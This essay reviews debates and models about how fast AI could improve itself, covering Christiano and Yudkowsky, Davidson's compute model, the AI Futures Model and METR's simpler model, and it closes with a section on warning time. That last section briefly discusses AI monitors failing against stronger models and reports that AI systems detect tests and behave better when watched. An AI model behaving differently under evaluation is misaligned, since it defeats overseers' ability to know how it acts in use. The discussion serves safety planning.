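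Language models have followed Christiano's description fairly closely. They could attempt a wide range of tasks while still bad at most of them, and then improved over several years. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 in 2021 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", and expected the deeper kind to come later. If he is right, AI has not yet crossed the threshold, and the record of language models is weak evidence of what crossing it would be like.

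### Self-improvement and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains enough from each improvement to keep improving. He begins with Fermi's Chicago reactor of December 1942, where the reaction grows only if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1.

Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, which implies a rise of about 16,000-fold. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken 1.4 seconds. An experimenter who kept adding uranium and relied on extrapolating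 the readings could have caused a disaster.

Yudkowsky describes three corresponding futures for AI. If the returns on self-improvement are too low, each gain produces a smaller one and progress fizzles out. If they are just high enough, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If they are much higher, an AI could rewrite its own software and buy or steal more computing power, improving enormously before anyone built another chip factory. He says he is not arguing by analogy and uses the reactor only to illustrate how a small change in one number can produce a completely different outcome.

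Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, rather than when it can double its ability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky thinks this misunderstands feedback loops. If each improvement triggers an average of k further improvements, the process dies out when k is 0.999 but grows exponentially when k is 1.001.

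The arithmetic partly supports each of them. When k is below 1, one initial improvement eventually produces a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, including itself. That total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k rose slowly, people would see AI greatly multiplying research before the process became self-sustaining. If k rose from 0.9 to above 1 in a week, they would have almost no time to react. METR found that AI help accounts for most of a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic. This suggests that a mediocre stage has begun, but it does not show how long that stage will last.

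Fermi avoided a disaster because he understood the physics and had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. AI developers have no comparable theory, as Yudkowsky stresses. But the lack of a theory also weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons as a reason to expect a jump, because physicists could explain why a bomb needed a critical mass, whereas nobody has identified a similar minimum for intelligence. Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. He has said he would be largely persuaded if the arguments about AI were anywhere near as strong as those for the bomb.

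AI Impacts objects more generally that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate everything else. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is less reassuring about a loop in which AI does the research that improves AI.

### Unused computing power

A new method could have a sudden effect if a large amount of computing power were already available to run it. Yudkowsky imagines developers who find a working design for general intelligence, run it on a hundred times as many chips and speed up some of its thoughts 10,000-fold.

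Training a model also takes far more computation than running one copy. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten chips to run. When training ends, the same chips can run 10,000 copies, so the number of capable AI workers seems to go from zero to 10,000 overnight.

AI Impacts replies that the chips would already have been running 10,000 copies of a slightly worse model. Copying can make a jump more important, but does not create one. And if extra computing power brought unusually large gains, developers would have bought more of it long before they reached human level. This reply is convincing if models improve gradually, but it fails if a new method can use chips far better than earlier methods could, which again requires a missing insight.

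One participant in the debate over *Foom and doom 1* considered the possibility that 30 to 300 times as much computation would take an AI from about two standard deviations above the median person to about 7.5, well beyond the best human. But he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation near the level of top humans. If that rate held over the whole range, the same rise would take almost 40,000 times as much computation. A company could perhaps get 30 times as much by diverting chips from other work, but it would have to build new data centres and factories to get 40,000 times as much.

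### None of the arguments beats the base rate

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a jump, including versions of those above. Another is that machines' skills are uneven. By the time a driverless car is safe enough to use, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so ability at that task would jump when the cars spread. The reply is that any technology that replaces another could have the same effect, yet large discontinuities are rare.

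The researchers found no argument strong enough to raise the probability of a large jump in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". They also called the question open, since many people who had thought about it disagreed.

Their conclusion depends on the base rate of discontinuities. When they wrote it, they had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years, far fewer than in their finished study. For a field moving as fast as AI, the base rate also depends heavily on whether one counts jumps per year or as a share of progress.

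In several replies, they also argue that other technologies share some feature of AI and have rarely jumped. For example, software is easy to copy, many inventions are simple, and many industries have feedback loops. But few past technologies had all these features at once, so the historical record is a weaker guide to the combination than to each feature alone.

### What they predicted and what happened

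People can now check several predictions from the 2021 exchange, at least in part. The table also includes the final odds for a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI win Olympiad gold by 2025? | Under 8% | Over 16% | Two reached gold level in July 2025 |
| How will coding assistants develop? | Steadily more useful, with income starting below $10 million a year and then doubling yearly | Five years of stagnation or a huge leap in two would not surprise him | Steadily more useful, with much faster growth in income |
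| How much will companies invest in AI? | Eventually trillions of dollars, before takeoff | Unlikely to reach trillions, because regulation would limit profits | Hundreds of billions a year by 2025 |
| Will Nvidia keep its high margin on AI chips? | No | No prediction | Its gross margin rose from about 65% to 75% between fiscal 2022 and 2025 |
| Will world growth reach 10% a year before takeoff? | Very likely | Doubtful | Still about 3% |

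Christiano set out the terms of the Olympiad bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), although the organisers certified only DeepMind's result. Yudkowsky had considered this outcome at least twice as likely as Christiano had. Based on this result alone, someone who previously trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one.

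The bet is better evidence about the speed of progress than about its shape. DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, one point short of gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) also attributes the result partly to luck in the choice of problems. Both gold-medal systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Neither solved the hardest, and Christiano had put the chance of an AI doing so by 2025 below 4%. He had said in advance that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner, so he did not regard it mainly as a test of whether progress jumps.

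Coding assistants improved through many versions, as Christiano expected, but he badly underestimated their revenue. Yearly doubling from $10 million in 2021 would have given $160 million in 2025. Late that year, Anthropic reported that its assistant Claude Code alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

The result of another proposed test depends heavily on which programs are compared. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view of current AI. DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had needed 20 billion frames to reach its best scores. But another version of MuZero reused old frames in training, and one commenter guessed that it would need only about four times as many frames to match EfficientZero.

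Christiano's main complaint is that Yudkowsky's view is compatible with almost anything happening until the end. He has since suggested a way to score it. Suppose someone who expects a jump thinks AI's yearly revenue just before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely. If revenue reaches $100 billion without a takeoff, four of the six ranges have been ruled out. Someone who expects gradual progress would have been almost certain of this outcome, while the person expecting a jump would have given it a one-in-three chance, so the odds should move threefold towards gradual progress.

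People who believe AI is missing an insight reply that they never made such a prediction, since revenue from current models doesn't necessarily indicate when someone will find a different method. That is fair, but it defends only one version of the jump view. The version in which AI remains commercially unimportant until just before takeoff is already much harder to defend.

### Whether slow adoption would soften a jump

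Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether a jump in capability would change the world suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect the last two stages to take decades in much of the economy. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

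Early figures on AI use support the distinction between what AI can do and how much people use it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Testing and regulation should slow adoption further in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, even a sudden leap in AI capabilities would affect most people gradually.

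Yudkowsky agrees that institutions are slow, but draws the opposite conclusion. Designing a vaccine can take a day, he says, and nearly all the remaining time goes to getting permission to sell it. Slow adoption would therefore keep moderately powerful AI from changing the economy much, so the world would still look normal when the first AI able to act without permission arrived.

Even without such an AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest inside AI companies. A company can use a new model for its own research within days, without waiting for customers or regulators. Christiano makes the related point that AI could become a large part of the economy through a few firms like Google, without most businesses adopting it. If AI research speeds up this way, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits and hide the change from the public, but would not slow the research.

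Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research is also limited by things outside the computer, such as the time it takes to run experiments and learn from real use. They add that intelligence alone does not give an AI power, because people can restrict what it can access and monitor what it does. Their case is strong for hospitals and factories, where progress depends on the physical world and many people's consent, but weaker for AI research and hacking, where the AI can do much of the work itself and test the results almost immediately.

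## What the assumption does to takeoff projections

Better AI can do more AI research, but each new improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Most models of takeoff combine these two effects in some version of the same equation. A modest change to one number in that equation can turn a three-year takeoff into a ten-year one, and neither takeoff involves a discontinuity.

### A feedback loop in one equation

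Let A be the level of AI technology, such as the amount of useful work AI can do with a fixed stock of chips. If the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same, the simplest version is

growth rate of A = k × A^s

Here k sets the starting pace, and s is the gain from better AI researchers minus the growing difficulty of new ideas. Suppose the gain is 0.7 and the difficulty is 0.5, so s is 0.2. Each time A doubles, better researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, while harder ideas divide it by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Overall, the growth rate rises by about 15%.

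Throughout each doubling, the growth rate is 2^s times what it was at the same stage of the previous one, so each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before. The table gives times in months for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, when the first takes six months. In the last column, a breakthrough produces the first three doublings at once.

| s | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten | All ten, after a jump worth three |
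|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 35 | 19 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 42 |
| −0.2 | 6.9 | 21 | 121 | 100 |

Without the breakthrough, every path is continuous. Even in the top row, each doubling is only 13% shorter than the one before. Raising s from 0 to 0.2 saves 25 months, which is more than the breakthrough saves in any row. A forecaster who worries only about jumps could therefore overlook the larger uncertainty.

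It would be hard to tell from early data which row applies, because the first two doublings take 11, 12 or 13 months, depending on the row. When s is positive, the curve is a hyperbola, which in this example reaches infinity after about 46 months.

Ability can grow at a different rate from A. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers exponential growth in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by software efficiency. Abilities could then grow linearly, exponentially or at a rate in between, depending on how strongly returns diminish.

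### Estimates of s on both sides of zero

Economists who have tried to estimate the strength of the loop can't yet tell whether s is positive. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the simplest models treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace one brilliant researcher. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the rest, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

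The weaker of the two therefore sets the long-run pace, and s becomes

β × (r − 1)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The return r is the number of times that efficiency or capability doubles, whichever is lower, when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52.

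Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If efficiency is the constraint, the central estimate gives ten doublings in about 54 months, and the ends of the interval give 164 and 15 months.

Tadepalli ran his model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the runs. This happened in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would do more to settle whether progress would accelerate by itself than better data on all his other inputs combined.

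In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which puts current AI below the threshold, though they think the figure has been rising. They also dispute I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, because if s is negative, progress slows even after AI has taken over all the research.

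METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has become about twice as fast doesn't determine the sign of s, because AI could double the pace of research once without making each later doubling quicker.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, written at Open Philanthropy, is the starting point for most of this work. Cotra had earlier estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and when companies could afford it, treating progress in algorithms as a steady trend. Davidson made progress in both algorithms and chips depend on research spending, which he expected to rise as AI became more valuable. He also assumed AI would do part of the research before it reached human level.

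The main inputs to Davidson's model are the effective compute needed for human-level AI, the growth of spending, the returns to research on chips and software, and the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that closing this gap takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. At fivefold growth a year, that would take nearly six years. His three-year takeoff implies growth of roughly 20-fold a year, which he thought possible because companies would spend heavily on training and AI would speed up research. In his simulations, automating research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

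Davidson considered gaps from tenfold to a billionfold between the training computation needed to automate the easiest fifth of tasks and that needed to automate all of them. At 20-fold annual growth, a tenfold gap closes in nine months, so takeoff can last under a year without any discontinuity. Davidson put the probability of a continuous takeoff that short at about 15%. One reason to expect a narrow gap is that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large needs roughly ten times as much computation to train. But AI's strengths are uneven, so it might automate the easiest fifth of tasks long before the rest.

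A sample calculation quoted by Astral Codex Ten shows why Davidson expected software to improve so fast near human level. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time human-level AI exists, the next doubling might be 100 times harder and take four million researcher-years. But a tenth of the chips used to train such an AI could run perhaps 100 million copies, which could share the work equally and finish in about two weeks.

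That result assumes that the copies never have to wait for anything. Davidson represents waiting with a parameter called ρ. If half of research depends on AI labour and half on something scarce, and AI multiplies the first half by x, total output rises by a factor of

(0.5 × x^ρ + 0.5)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the scarce half limits the total however large x becomes. Davidson used −0.5, which limits the gain in this example to fourfold. The limit is only 1.4-fold at −2 and about 100-fold at −0.15. No one has observed an economy with 100 million artificial researchers, so the choice of ρ rests on much more ordinary cases.

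Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters often adjust such inputs until the predicted date matches prevailing opinion, though Davidson had less opinion to match on the length of takeoff.

### The AI Futures Model

Computation and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating his inputs moves human-level AI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Its model, released in December 2025, extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate coding, then projects AI's progress through several milestones.

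| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the human coders at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, choosing experiments as well as the best human |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

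Before the first milestone, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. The curve's ceiling is slightly above 100%, so AI can eventually do every task. Until then, the tasks that still need people limit how fast coding can go. Faster coding lets a company prepare experiments sooner, but it still needs chips to run them.

The second stage depends on research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn as much as possible from each experiment. In the original settings, a top human researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median one. AI moves up this scale and eventually beyond it as effective compute grows. Better taste raises output without more chips, so it drives the fastest takeoffs.

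If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case (s ≈ −0.26). Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the older *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 13 years in the new median case and 19 months in the older model.

The full model projects a faster takeoff than that 13-year figure suggests, because coding and chip supply improve too. With Lifland's settings, it gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with automating the wider economy.

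### How its forecasts moved

The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Most of the change came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence. The older version had not properly allowed for research getting harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Fixing these problems, along with other changes to how the model represents early AI speeding up research, accounted for about two years of a five-year delay. Including the chips needed for experiments added roughly another year.

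In response to new evidence, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

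The projected date of the Automated Coder depends most on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. In December, Kokotajlo calculated that replacing his accelerating curve with a plain exponential would push the date back five years, to 2034. But an exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030. The data cannot yet distinguish these curves reliably.

For this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would need 20. He assumed that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, would double every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If uplift were 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation would give 44 months.

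Extrapolating uplift, company revenue and the time horizon gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, but he chose the parameters for all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The group also judges that events have been moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. This comparison is a useful check on the forecasts so far, but it does not test what they predict after AI takes over coding. The speed at which AI's research taste improves is among the most important inputs for that later period. The forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

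### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa at METR tested how much of this complexity matters. His model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Software efficiency S improves each year by

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is computation and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 90% of tasks has the same effect as having ten times as many people, and automating 99% has the same effect as 100 times as many. The exponent α greatly reduces the benefit. If it is 0.25, a hundredfold gain in effective labour raises research output only about threefold.

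The automated share f follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa thinks going from 50% to 73% automation would plausibly take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He estimates that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from more chips. At that pace, going from 50% to 73% would take 7 to 20 months, and going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

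Kwa deliberately left out full automation, research taste and any acceleration in the time horizon trend, so software efficiency in his model grows slightly slower than exponentially. Even so, his median date for 99% automation is 2032, and by 2035 most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output and software at least 1,000 times as efficient.

Kwa's dates depend mainly on β and on how much effective compute each step of automation requires. Both would have to be unfavourable to push 99% automation past 2036. But he describes his inputs as educated guesses, and he spent only about 15 hours on the model. He would have liked to test it on past data, as Farmer and Lafond tested their cost forecasts, but AI did very little AI research before 2025. When a simple model agrees with a complicated one, the extra detail may not matter much, but the assumptions they share could still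 be wrong.

### Chips, experiments and new methods

Computing power could limit takeoff even if AI labour became almost free. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu ask whether researchers can substitute for the chips used in experiments. If they can, millions of AI researchers could sustain progress by designing smaller or better experiments, but if the two are strong complements, extra researchers would soon have to wait for chips.

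Supplying more chips may also take longer as companies grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year of delay. Under that assumption, a cluster that simple extrapolation predicts for around 2030 would arrive around 2035. Companies could still expand their training runs quickly for a year or two by taking chips from other uses, but that would leave fewer for experiments.

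The AI Futures Model does include a limited supply of chips for experiments, and Lifland replies that a company with abundant AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer chips. Originally, however, the model let a company apply software improvements without retraining its AI. Adding the training runs made takeoff somewhat slower. Omitting such a delay affects the fastest projections most, because in them even a few weeks of training could last longer than a doubling.

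In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard models also assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even with diminishing returns. Trammell compares this to sending more and more engineers into a robot factory and expecting its productivity to double within ten minutes. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a sequence in which some experiments need the results of earlier ones.

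Better tools for dividing and combining research could raise that limit. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer or never happen. AI researchers may be unusually easy to coordinate, since new copies can start with all the information the others have. But a million copies with the same habits may repeat one another's mistakes. Trammell proposes giving growing teams of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when additional agents stop helping.

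None of these models includes a new paradigm that suddenly makes the old relation between computation and ability irrelevant. Davidson set this possibility aside, though he gave a large discontinuity near human level a probability of about 6%. Kokotajlo has considered adding a yearly chance that a new method changes the slope of the time horizon trend. He expects such methods to arrive soon after AI research speeds up, in which case a smooth takeoff could itself produce a jump. This argument is reasonable but gives no basis for choosing the size of the jump, so the models' error bands are probably too narrow.

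### Warning time

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that software improvements could outpace society's ability to prepare, because they need no new factories. The equation gives a rough estimate of the time available. The next table starts after five of the ten doublings from the first example. In the last column, a new method provides three more doublings at once.

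| s | Months left without a jump | Months left after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 4 |
| 0 | 30 | 12 |
| −0.2 | 81 | 39 |

Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and hire people to enforce it. If it starts at the fifth doubling, it will be ready in time when s is 0 and there is no jump, but not when s is 0.2. With s at 0.2, it would have to start after about three doublings, when growth is only 50% faster than at the beginning. A jump at that point would leave it about nine months.

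A government or company could also slow the research itself. Halving k doubles every figure in the table. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Kokotajlo's proposal for roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, partly to allow time for safety research. A slowdown helps whether or not s is positive, but even slower research could find a method that skips several steps.

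Monitoring the trend is most useful when progress is continuous. With s at 0.2, the growth rate has doubled by the fifth doubling. Detecting that acceleration within two to three months, as Ho and colleagues' index did in simulations, would leave about nine months to act. Monitoring can confirm a jump only after it happens, so any warning has to come from another source, such as unpublished results inside the laboratories.

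Tests of AI capabilities also become less informative as AI improves. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said its expanded set of time horizon tasks was already nearly saturated. Its trials of coding uplift had also become unreliable, partly because developers refused to work without AI on the tasks where they expected it to help most. Longer tasks also cost more to build and time. A planner who relies on trend monitoring needs to pay for the next set of tests before models master the current one.

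Safety test results go out of date sooner when doublings speed up. With s at 0.2, a company that tested its models once a year would test them shortly after the second and fifth doublings, then not again until after all ten. Testing after every doubling would solve that problem, as long as each test took less time than the next doubling. A six-month study begun after the seventh doubling would finish at about the tenth, and its results would describe a system at one-eighth of the current level.

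Repeated tests on slightly stronger models can also show whether a safeguard is starting to fail. In METR's experiments, how reliably one AI model caught another pursuing a hidden task depended on their relative strength. If progress is gradual, a company can track this and replace the monitor before it falls too far behind. A sudden jump to a model eight times as far along leaves the company no intermediate results to learn from. METR also notes that AI systems typically detect when people are testing them and behave better as a result, so even a test of the current model may not show how it will behave in use.
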